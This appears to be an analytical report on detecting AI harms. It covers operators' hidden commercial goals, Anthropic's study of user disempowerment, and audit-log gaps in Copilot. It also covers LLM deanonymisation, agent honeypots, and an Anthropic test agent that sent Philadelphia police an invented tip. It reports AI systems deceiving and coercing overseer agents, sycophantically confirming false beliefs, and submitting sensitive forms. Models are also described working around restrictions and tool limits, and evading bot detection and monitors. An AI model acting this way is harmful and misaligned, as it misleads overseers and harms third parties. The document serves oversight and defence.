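Linking a reply to the operator was much harder. Models sometimes push an option without being told to, so the auditor has to distinguish these cases from instructed ones. On commercial models not seen in training, the detectors did this with an AUROC of 0.94 when the instruction was open, but only 0.53, barely better than chance, when it told the assistant to conceal its goal. Two people who tried a sample of the concealed cases got 56% and 66% right. Adding examples of concealed goals to the training data raised the detectors' AUROC to 0.84, though an operator could switch to a style of concealment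 that the examples did not cover.

The provider is better placed than the auditor because it could read the operator's instruction in the model's input, unless the operator had trained the preference into the model. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals, so that an auditor could look them up. This would help with honest operators, and regulators could hold dishonest ones to the goals they had registered.

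### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

A provider can also search for harmful influence that no operator asked for. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three forms of what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation might distort the user's beliefs about reality, the user might hand moral judgements to the AI, or the user might let it make decisions or take actions that ought to reflect the user's own values. This category is broader than manipulation because it includes cases where the user asks for the influence.

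A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe" and described the behaviour it found. Software grouped similar descriptions, so the researchers could study the patterns without reading users' conversations.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two forms was rarer. The classifier also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. It found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. The potential for false beliefs most often came from Claude agreeing with what the user already thought. In some conversations,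 Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution.

Users are unlikely to report many of these conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A provider that relied on complaints would miss users who were pleased with the chatbot's responses.

An automated classifier of this kind can estimate how often a described pattern appears and which topics it is most common in. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Such estimates can help a company decide what to fix in its next model.

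The classifier cannot establish that a conversation changed anyone's mind, because the user may have already held the same belief and would have kept it anyway. It also cannot check the user's circumstances. Someone who says that a former partner is following them may be deluded or may be right, and the transcript alone may not be enough to tell which. Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations, so they would have missed influence that built up over several weeks. They treat their figures for actual harm as a likely lower bound, since people who regret taking advice may never return to say so.

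Even an accurate count of manipulative tactics may be a poor guide to their effect. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro covert goals in experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India (*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 2026). The frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how often the model changed people's beliefs or behaviour. A monitor that counts cues could therefore flag failed attempts and miss successful ones.

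### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a provider checks one million conversations, of which 100 are manipulative. Its classifier detects 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It finds 90 manipulative conversations but also flags 9,999 innocent ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged conversations is manipulative. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each flagged conversation would need about 840 hours to find the 90 real cases.

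The same classifier would do much better if manipulation were more common:

| Manipulative conversations per million | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 760 | 684 | 9,992 | 6.4% |
| 91,000 | 81,900 | 9,090 | 90% |

The middle row uses the rate at which Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs. The bottom row uses the share of exploitative replies in one of Jiang and colleagues' test sets, which was 9.1%. Their best detector on that set found 67% of the exploitative replies, and 65% of the replies it flagged were exploitative, so it wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the others. With the same error rates and 100 real cases in a million, it would find 67 of them and raise more than 35,000 false alarms.

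A second check on the flagged conversations would help if it made different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates as the classifier in the example, and its errors were independent, 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones would remain, few enough for people to review. But two language models given the same transcript may well misclassify the same conversations. Evidence from outside the conversation, such as the operator's instructions, would be more valuable.

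False alarms also make it hard to estimate how common a rare problem is. A provider can correct for them by subtracting the expected number from the total flagged, but only if it knows the false alarm rate precisely. If it assumes that its classifier wrongly flags 1% of conversations and the real figure is 1.1%, the estimate will be off by about 1,000 conversations, ten times the number of manipulative ones.

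This matters for the figures from Claude. In the researchers' validation, over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, so rating a "moderate" conversation "severe" counted as agreement. A false-alarm rate of 0.076% could in principle produce the entire severe figure. The detailed patterns in the grouped descriptions make that unlikely, but the true rate could still be noticeably lower than the reported one. It could also be higher, because the initial screening missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

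### When the target is another agent

An agent can also influence another agent, including one assigned to check its work. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) told one agent to influence another through persuasion, deception or coercion. In three of their five settings, the target was an overseer that had to approve or reject a request under a written policy. One request was to accept code with a security flaw. The researchers gave the overseer grounds to reject every request. In the other two settings, the agents were peers who arranged a meeting or worked on related research. In the coercion runs, the influencing agent had tools that could penalize the target or put a named person at risk of harm.

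| Instruction to the influencing agent | Rise in overseer's approval rate | Got its preferred meeting time |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 18.9 points | 36.3% |
| Deceive | 31.2 points | 69.7% |
| Coerce | 5.7 points | 53.5% |

When not instructed to influence the other agent unfairly, the agent got its preferred meeting time in only 2.7% of runs. However, persuasion and coercion often backfired, leaving the agents with no meeting in 35% and 45% of runs, respectively. The team tested only persuasion in the research setting, where it made the other agent 21 percentage points more likely to change direction.

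The rise in approvals partly reflects the design of the experiment. An agent instructed to influence the overseer could keep trying after a rejection, whereas a baseline run ended at the first decision, so the comparison measures persistence as well as skill. The combined effect is still relevant because an agent might well be able to resubmit a request in practice.

In these experiments, the overseer was both the target of the influence and the only safeguard against it. It handled threats much better than lies. It named the coercion in 80% of its rejections after a threat, but its approvals never gave the threat as a reason, so someone who later read only an approval would find no sign that a threat had contributed to it. The threat may not have contributed, since the influencing agent almost always offered arguments as well.

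The researchers did have complete logs, and afterwards used language models to check them against each scenario's documents. In the oversight settings, they found false claims in 57% of the persuasion runs, even though the instructions had forbidden the agent to make things up. A provider with the same logs and documents could therefore catch many lies that the overseer had accepted. Smith and colleagues also asked the influencing agents whether they had said anything they believed to be false. The share of false claims that the agents admitted ranged from 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so asking an agent is a poor substitute for checking its claims.

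The log checks also missed some unfounded claims. In the code reviews, influencing agents made claims they had no way of verifying about how the software would run, such as which traffic would reach it, and the overseer repeated these claims as fact. The checks did not count them as false because the documents neither confirmed nor contradicted them. To test such a claim, a monitor would need access to the system the agents were discussing as well as a record of what they said about it.

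## Reading company files without an audit entry

An agent may read a confidential file without writing anything about it, whereas an agent that persuades someone has to write text that a provider can check. To find out who has read what, companies rely on audit logs, which record who did what in their systems and when.

Audit logs tend to record reads less thoroughly than writes. When someone edits or deletes a file, the file itself changes, so a colleague may notice and an older version may survive. A file looks the same after someone has read it, so if the log has no entry, there may be no other evidence. People and software also read far more than they write, which makes read logs large and expensive to search. Some cloud companies have sold the most detailed read logs as an optional extra.

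### The 2023 theft of US government email

A theft that involved no AI shows how much can depend on a read log. In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government broke into the Microsoft email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the official US investigation, they used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login tokens, so Microsoft's systems accepted the hackers as valid users. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

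Microsoft's MailItemsAccessed log recorded access to messages, but only for customers who paid for the premium audit service. The State Department paid for it, and few if any other victims did. The department's security staff had also written a rule that raised an alert when an unusual application read a mailbox. The forged tokens made the hackers look like legitimate users, but the application details in the log exposed them.

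The State Department noticed the anomalies on 15 June, two days after the earliest mailbox access it reported to the FBI. The Commerce Department, which had no premium licence, learned of its breach from Microsoft on 23 June, 17 days after the hackers first got in. Microsoft then switched on the fuller log for the department but could not supply past entries because it had never collected them.

Buying the log would not have been enough. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail because it was so large. The State Department's rule had raised false alarms before, so somebody still had to investigate an alert that could have been normal activity.

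In July 2023, Microsoft announced that it would give more customers access to its logs. It added about 30 of them, including MailItemsAccessed, to its standard service and extended the default retention period from 90 to 180 days. Microsoft told customers to expect the standard release between June and September 2024. It warned that the new logs could increase the data flowing into customers' security tools up to tenfold, and it left the logs of search queries off by default. The Board wanted cloud companies to go further and log all access to customers' business data, including access by the companies themselves, at no extra charge.

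### Copilot summaries with no file in the log

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recreated part of the email theft and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries in MailItemsAccessed. The log for Microsoft 365 Copilot was less dependable. Copilot is an AI assistant that can find and summarise a company's documents, including those in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. The audit log normally records which files Copilot opened and for whom.

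On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, was testing software that relied on the audit log when he found that some of these records were missing. His account for Pistachio, *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, explains that a user could get a summary of a file without the file appearing in the log by wording the request a certain way. Users who weren't trying to hide anything could therefore have caused the same gap by accident.

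Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) explains that the audit event existed but lacked the file's name, whereas Korman describes the log as empty. An investigator could probably have seen that an employee used Copilot at three o'clock, but not that Copilot had opened the payroll file. The flaw gave users no new access, because Copilot can open only what the signed-in user can open. It would have mattered most when somebody misused access they already had, for example by gathering documents before joining a competitor.

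Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft immediately. By 10 July, Copilot's behaviour had changed without explanation, and on 2 August Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", which is below "critical", and told him on 14 August that it did not plan to inform customers. When Office 365 for IT Pros tested the fix, the log listed the files that Copilot had used.

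The problem was at least a year old by then. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, founder of an AI start-up, had described it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. Anyone who saw that talk could have used the flaw until Microsoft fixed it.

Korman and Microsoft disagreed about whether the flaw should have a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft first told him that it issues CVEs only when customers need to act. But Microsoft had promised in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) to issue CVEs for critical cloud flaws even when customers have nothing to install. Microsoft then pointed out that the flaw was rated "important" rather than critical. Korman accepts that this fits Microsoft's policy but objects to the policy itself, because the CVE programme's rules also recommend an entry when other organisations need to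 assess their risk.

His objection is persuasive. The fix corrected only future records. A hospital that had relied on the old ones to show who had opened a patient's file had no way of knowing it had a risk to assess. The Cyber Safety Review Board had already recommended in 2024 that cloud companies disclose all vulnerabilities through the CVE process, including those that customers don't need to patch.

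OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) notes that nobody has reported direct harm. This is weak reassurance, because the flaw removed the evidence an organisation would need to discover the harm. Office 365 for IT Pros found that Microsoft 365 also stores Copilot's replies in separate compliance records, which may give some customers a partial substitute for the missing evidence. A company that kept these records could search them for summaries of its confidential files, if it knew what to search for.

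Logging gaps can also return after a fix. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in August 2025, four kinds of change to an agent in Microsoft's tool for building custom agents left no log entry. These included removing the agent's login requirement and turning off its conversation log. Someone who made both of these settings changes could then question the agent anonymously about the company's data, with no record of the conversation. Microsoft fixed all four gaps by early October. Datadog found in November that two had reappeared, and in March 2026 Microsoft said it could not reproduce the problem.

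Korman and Datadog both found missing entries by performing an action themselves and then checking the log for it. Companies could run such tests regularly on files and agents created for the purpose. An automated monitor that only reads the log is unlikely to find this kind of gap, because a missing entry does not set off an alert.

### When the log shows a person's name

A log can record every read without showing that an agent was involved, for example when the agent works with its user's permissions. This is probably more common than missing entries, because it doesn't require a bug.

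Suppose Maria asks an agent to summarise her team's contracts. The log may show that Maria opened 40 files in two minutes. The speed suggests software was involved, but it doesn't identify the software or show what she asked for. If hidden instructions in one of the contracts sent the agent looking through payroll files, the log would make her appear responsible for that too.

When Copilot's logging works, Microsoft says the records include the user, the agent's name and ID, each file opened, and whether Microsoft detected hidden instructions in that file. Copilot's reads also have their own record type, so they don't look like the user's ordinary file access. For many AI applications from other companies, customers have to turn on similar records and pay according to how many they collect.

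Microsoft warns in a white paper that these other applications can read SharePoint files on behalf of a signed-in user and move the contents outside the company's systems. Microsoft sells a competing product, so it has an interest in making its rivals look risky. But an application that acts with a user's permissions creates an attribution problem regardless of who makes it.

Several agents may also share an API key, a secret code that a program uses to identify itself to a service. The log then shows the key, which any of them could have used. BRG's *AI Agents Are Creating an Enterprise Visibility Gap* (2026), a short notice from a consultancy, warns that shared keys make it hard to tell which agent acted and what data it accessed. It gives no figures on how often this happens.

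Giving each agent its own credentials would solve part of the problem. The log would also need to record who started the agent. Otherwise, a company could trace a read to "contract assistant 7" without learning that Maria had started it. In the email theft, the user's identity looked valid but the application's did not, which is a good reason to record both.

### Measuring how much of the chain a log recovers

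*Auditable Agents* proposes two measures of how well a record supports attribution. Each action has a responsibility chain, which runs from whatever carried out the action back to the person or organisation that started it. An auditor follows this chain back and stops at the first missing link.

Attribution completeness = actions with a fully recovered chain ÷ all relevant actions

Attribution chain depth = total links recovered ÷ all relevant actions

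The five invented reads below include examples of the problems described above.

| File read | True chain | What the log shows | Links recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales report | File tool → agent A → Maria | The whole chain | 3 of 3 |
| Price list | File tool → agent C → Omar | The whole chain | 3 of 3 |
| Payroll file | File tool → agent B → agent A → Maria | File tool and agent B | 2 of 4 |
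| Contract | File tool → agent A → Maria | File tool and Maria | 1 of 3 |
| Board paper | File tool → agent A → Maria | Nothing | 0 of 3 |

The log recovers two of the five chains in full, so attribution completeness is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. It recovers nine links altogether, so attribution chain depth is 9 ÷ 5, or 1.8 links per chain, compared with a true average of 3.2.

The contract scores only one link because the log omits the agent between the file tool and Maria. An investigator can't tell from the log whether Maria opened the contract herself. This is an important gap, even though the log gives her name, which is probably what the investigator wants most.

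Chain depth can mislead when chains differ in length. A log that recovers four links of every six-link chain scores 4 without reaching a person, while one that fully recovers every three-link chain scores 3. Calculating either measure also requires knowing the true chains, so a company can do it in a test, where it sets up the actions itself, but usually not from its ordinary logs.

*Auditable Agents* separately measures whether an action appears in the record and whether the record has enough detail to reconstruct it. The Copilot flaw affected the second, because the log recorded the event without the file name. The paper also proves that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant record contains, an auditor cannot determine whether someone broke the rule. For example, a company that allows only its personnel department to read payroll files could not check compliance from a log without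 file names, however many events the log recorded.

The paper does not report attribution completeness or chain depth for any real system. Its evidence about existing agents is indirect and comes from a scan of six open-source agent projects, which found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. About 64% of the 617 involved tools that accepted unchecked input from the model. Such weaknesses could make an agent's records less trustworthy, but their number does not measure how many actions the records miss.

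The researchers also tested Aegis, their own program for checking an agent's tool calls before they run. Aegis writes a signed record of each call, including the arguments and the result. In the tests, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which suggests that detailed logging need not slow agents down much, although this figure excludes storing and searching the records. Aegis records which agent made the call and in which session, but not the full chain of delegation. For the payroll file in the table, it might identify agent B without showing that agent A had passed on a request from Maria.

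### What a complete read log would miss

If a company recorded every read, along with the file, the agent and the person who started the agent, it could list everyone who had opened a leaked document, directly or through an agent. It could also look for unusual patterns, as the State Department did. One such pattern would be a scheduling agent that starts opening legal files.

However, people would appear from the log to have learned more than they had, because Copilot may open several files while looking for an answer, including some the user never sees. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a law firm's concern that the other side in a lawsuit could demand all the files Copilot opened, since the records link them to the user's request.

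The log would also miss what the agent inferred. An agent might read a travel booking, a calendar and a law firm's invoice, and conclude that the company is about to buy a rival. The log would contain three routine entries and no mention of the purchase. Stricter permissions on the acquisition papers would not help, because the agent never opened them. (An agent can draw similar conclusions from public text, where no company log applies at all.)

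A read log also wouldn't show where the information went next. If the agent emailed its conclusion, the mail system might have a record, but if it answered on screen, the user could repeat the answer over the phone. Microsoft's audit records for Copilot list an ID for each prompt and reply but not the text, so an investigator has to find the conversation elsewhere. Companies could keep every conversation for longer, though this would somewhat reduce employees' privacy. Even then, an agent with long-term memory could use information a year after reading it, without a new read to log. By that time, the original entry might have passed its 180-day limit.

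## Identifying people from what they have posted

An AI agent can read public posts and work out who wrote them, which researchers call deanonymisation or re-identification. The websites record ordinary page views, if they record anything, and the writer sees nothing. A stalker could find a victim's new account this way, or a government could learn which names its critics post under.

### From guessing traits to naming people

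*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models can infer personal traits from casual remarks. In one example, somebody complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns. The researchers gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked about eight traits. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time overall, with 97.8% for sex, its best result, 86.2% for location, and 62.5% for income, its worst.

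The researchers decided the "right" answers themselves after reading the profiles, so these scores measure agreement with careful human readers. The models did the work at about a hundredth of the cost, so GPT-4 matters even if it is no more accurate than those readers. Deleting the obvious clues helped only partly. GPT-4 still got about 55% of locations right after a commercial tool had removed place names, dates and similar details.

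*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses people's traits to identify them. A language model first summarises what each user's posts reveal. Software compares the summaries and shortlists accounts that resemble the target. A model then examines the shortlist and picks the likeliest match. The system scores its confidence in that match and makes no guess if the score is too low.

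To test this, the team needed users whose identities they could confirm, so they found 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then tried to find each owner among about 89,000 users. They also split individual Reddit users' comment histories in two and tried to match the halves. One test separated comments on the main film forum from those on smaller film forums, and another separated older comments from newer ones, with a year's gap between them.

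Recall is the share of findable users whom the system identifies correctly, and precision is the share of its guesses that are right. An attacker who guesses only when very confident gains precision but loses recall. The comparison method adapts a 2008 attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

| Test | Older method, recall at 99% precision | New system, recall at 90% precision | New system, recall at 99% precision |
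|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 0.1% | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| Reddit film forums | 0% | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Reddit, older to newer comments | 0.2% | 67.3% | 38.4% |

The 45.1% may be too high. The paper's separate analysis of how results change with the number of candidates gives 33.0% for the same 89,000 users at the same precision. That analysis also suggests that having many candidates does little to protect people from being identified, since at 90% precision, recall fell only from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000.

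### What the figures mean for 1,000 users

Suppose 1,000 Reddit users have each abandoned one account and opened another, and an attacker looks for the new accounts among 10,000. At the rates in the bottom row of the table, the results would be:

| Precision the attacker chooses | Correct matches | Wrong matches | No guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 673 | 75 | 252 |
| 99% | 384 | 4 | 612 |

The wrong matches can do harm too, because the attacker may expose or harass people who never wrote the posts.

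This example assumes that every user has a second account to find. If few do, the attacker has many more chances to make a false match. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a version of their system would still reach 9% recall at 90% precision if only one user in 10,000 had a match. At that rate, an attacker would have to check ten million users to include 1,000 who had a match. The system would correctly identify 90 of them, and 90% precision would allow only 10 wrong matches across all ten million users. But the team tested only 5,000 users who had no match. Even if the system made no false matches among those 5,000, its true rate could still be one in 2,000, which would produce about 5,000 wrong names alongside the 90 correct ones. The team calls its conclusion a conjecture, and it deserves less weight than the results in the table.

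The researchers also gave an AI agent a web search tool and descriptions of 338 Hacker News users, again without direct identifiers. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per person. Of 36 Reddit users who had discussed their careers, it named only nine correctly. All these people had publicly linked themselves to their real names, so they probably gave away more than someone trying to hide would.

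### Later tests

The older method's near-zero scores partly reflect messy data it was not designed for. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested the older method and language models on the Netflix ratings. Given two of a person's ratings, with errors added, GPT-5 picked the right record out of 1,000 in 79.2% of cases, compared with 56.0% for the older method and 53.3% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, all three scored above 97%. Language models' main advantage seems to be that they can work from ordinary writing, which is what most people leave online.

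Two later papers used 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published with the names removed. Lermen and colleagues had already picked out 33 scientists in this collection who had talked about their past research, and identified nine of them. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) covers the whole collection and reports 43 verified matches, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) reports 53 matches in the same interviews. Nobody outside Anthropic can settle which count is more accurate without a list of the participants' real names.

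Wen and Li therefore created 822 synthetic interviews based on real people whose identities they knew. The five best of 15 model configurations identified 47% to 48% of them, and two of those five used downloadable models. This is far above 3.4%, but the researchers had chosen people with public web pages. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026), which tried to identify people from search records, likewise targeted people such as lawyers, who often have detailed biographies online, and notes that the risk may be lower for others.

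### Who could notice

The target could hardly notice at all. Nobody has to contact them, log in to their account or change anything they have written.

The provider can read the request, but models seldom refused one in 2023. Google's refused 10.7% of Staab and colleagues' requests, Anthropic's 2.8% and Meta's none. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can reliably detect deanonymisation, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. A monitor that looked for requests to identify someone would also miss cases where the user never asks for a name. In a controlled test by Ko and colleagues, Claude 4.5 linked anonymous records to the right person in 16 of 20 such cases, where the task was a harmless analysis.

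A provider could also instruct its model not to identify people. Wen and Li tried this on 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved, and average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the model had already retrieved it during its search. Gemini 3.1 Pro never named the right person under this instruction, yet it retrieved the name in 62% of interviews. A monitor that checked only final answers would record this as a complete success, so the provider would have to check the searches as well. Some identifications involve no searches to check. Three downloadable models identified the person in 15% to 28% of the 822 synthetic interviews with no web search, using only their training. If someone ran these models on private hardware, there would be no outside record.

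A website can look for unusually heavy traffic or for signs that a visitor is automated. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) found that Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one of seven browsing agents. The paper's own classifier, trained on visits by those agents and 56 students, reached 99.9% precision and recall using typing, scrolling and mouse movements. With browser details alone, it reached 88% precision and 84% recall. The visitors had to book a flight, shop and write a forum post, which produced much more behaviour to measure than only reading old comments would.

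*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) reports that its classifiers recognised all 24 human visits in a test, and that their only errors were confusing agents with simpler bots. This is encouraging, but 24 visits are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged one human visit in ten would still have about an 8% chance of getting all 24 right.

Blocking agents is no more dependable. Fayolle and colleagues put common defences on their test sites, including puzzles meant to stop bots. Two agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 got past all of them. A robots.txt file, which site owners use to ask crawlers to stay away, stopped only the one tool that obeys such files by default. Even if a site's operator recognised an agent, they still wouldn't know whether it was compiling a reading list or trying to identify somebody.

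### Decoys for automated visitors

A honeypot is a decoy system that legitimate users have no reason to visit, so almost any visitor is suspicious and false alarms are less of a problem. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) put decoy servers online with hidden instructions that a language model might follow but an ordinary program would ignore. They also timed the replies, since people take longer than models to read and type. In about three months, they recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and identified eight possible AI agents, or about one per million attempts.

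The count of eight includes only visitors that followed the bait instructions. Far more agents may have visited, because an agent that ignored the instructions would have looked like an ordinary bot. The count could also include people, because one visitor followed the instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands.

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoys that help identify an agent's model, though not its operator, without relying on hidden instructions. A visitor must write some text, such as a note explaining a change, before the decoy reveals what look like valuable passwords. Models write such notes differently, and some give their own names when a form asks. The system picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the names became unreliable,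 but the writing still helped to identify the model.

Agents may learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an agent recognised 97% of open-source honeypots when it had a list of clues and 19% without one.

Both experiments involved agents that attack servers, and those agents have to type commands or send requests. A forum could try a similar trap for agents that only read, by planting the profile of an invented user. But search engines and curious people open profiles too, so a visit would be weaker evidence than an attempt to break into a fake server. The agent also wouldn't have to write anything that might reveal its model.

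### A slow reader with a stored copy

All the site's methods depend on the reader visiting the site. For the Reddit test that compared older and newer comments, Lermen and colleagues used archives of comments that anyone could download. Reddit received no request when the models read them, so it had no traffic to measure and no mouse movements to analyse. The archive's host might log the download, but a log of someone downloading the whole archive would not show whom they were looking for. If the archive contained a planted profile, the reader could open it without alerting anyone. The profile would work as a decoy only if the reader later acted on it, for example by emailing the invented user.

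Even without an archive, an agent investigating one person may need only a few dozen pages, which it could open over a week at the pace of an interested human. A traffic limit low enough to catch it would also catch many of the forum's regular readers.

### Protection that doesn't depend on detection

Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit automated access and bulk downloads. This would make it harder to collect tens of thousands of candidate accounts, but it would do less to protect a person somebody has already singled out, and it would not affect archives already in circulation.

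Publishing less helps in both cases. In the Reddit film test, at 90% precision, the system found 3.1% of users who had discussed one film in both sets of forums and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more.

Organisations can also rewrite interviews before publishing them. Li and colleagues tested this on the 53 interviews they had found identifiable. Standard software that removes names and similar details left 26 to 40 of them identifiable, depending on the attacking model. The best versions of their rewriting method, which also makes revealing context vaguer, left zero to seven identifiable. The rewritten interviews kept about three-quarters of the information that researchers might want to analyse.

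Replacing true details with plausible false ones is a less reliable defence against identification. Wen and Li found that it cut average accuracy from 75.1% to 34.2%, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

Forum users could make their own posts vaguer in the same way, but a person asking for advice about a rare illness may need to give the details that identify them. Deleting the post afterwards does not delete copies that others have already downloaded.

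## The false tip to Philadelphia police and other acts completed by people

On the night of 18 July 2026, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder. The police had a copy of the tip, but nothing in it showed that an AI had written it. They learned this 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. An agent that only reads old posts, by contrast, may leave the affected party with no record at all.

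### What the agent wrote

In an automated test, Anthropic had told the agent to think up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police ask the public for information about open cases. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the agent's instructions never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive". They did not rule out submitting forms, and a false witness statement doesn't delete or break anything, so the agent could send one without clearly violating them.

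In the tip, the agent claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report, notes that the website gave no description of the killer. The agent asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty, so detectives would have had no way to reach the sender.

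Anthropic's provisional view is that the agent was only producing example content for its task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. This is plausible, since nothing in the task as Anthropic describes it gave the agent a reason to deceive the police. The agent's intent matters to Anthropic in deciding what to change in its training, but a detective could have wasted time looking for the witness either way.

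### Most of the delay came before anyone noticed

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July, 11:27 p.m. | The agent submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The discovery date comes from the police statement, which attributes it to Anthropic. Anthropic's report says it shared the finding with the police on 8 October. According to Bot Mutiny, TechCrunch reported that the company notified the police on 7 October and met them the next day, which probably explains the difference.

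The police called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable. Anthropic learned of the incident on 28 September, 72 days into the 81-day delay. Telling the police immediately would have shortened the delay by nine days, whereas a monitor that caught the tip as the agent sent it could have prevented the delay entirely.

After hearing from Anthropic, the police searched the site's tip records and found the submission, which had gone to spam and never reached homicide investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). As a result, no detective wasted time on the tip or had a chance to question where it came from. Officials did not explain why it went to spam, though the reason might have been the empty contact fields, the wording, or some sign of automation. This single case therefore can't show how often the site would stop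 similar tips.

### Only Anthropic could link the tip to the agent

The police had the text and time of an anonymous tip. The web server may also have logged an IP address, but this would not have identified the agent run. Anthropic had the rest of the evidence, including the agent's instructions. It was both the operator and the provider, so it didn't need another company's help to connect the tip with the run that produced it.

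An ordinary customer's agent might have been harder to trace. If a customer had run the same task through Anthropic's API, the default 30-day retention period for stored text would have ended on 17 August, six weeks before Anthropic found the tip. Attribution would then probably have depended on the customer's own log.

Keeping the transcripts doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the important one. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had searched its records for cases in which its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, as it describes in its September assessment of those intrusions. A first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company thought a model could have reached the internet, and it found three incidents. But the scan missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. When staff came across these in August, they found a fourth incident,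 from January.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first check for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found no other cases as severe as the first four. Anthropic published this result on 9 September, 19 days before it discovered the false tip.

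The search may not have included the Philadelphia transcript, or it may have included the transcript without flagging it because the reviewers were looking for something worse. Anthropic considers the tip and similar actions significantly less severe than the intrusions. A search for intrusions could miss an agent that lied on a public form but otherwise used it normally.

### What Anthropic changed

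Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the actions into four kinds. Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including the police tip, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-reading tool. Fortune reports a separate incident in which a model submitted forms to an unnamed government website when it should have stopped first.

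Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. It attributes most of the cases to persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This explanation fits the Philadelphia police tip poorly, because the agent finished its task without meeting any obstacle. Training a model to stop when it meets a restriction might therefore do little to prevent another false tip.

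Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring is reliable. It has also stopped some public evaluations or moved them offline, and is moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems. Disconnecting a test agent reliably keeps it from writing to the police, but Anthropic can't disconnect the agents that customers use to fill in forms on real websites.

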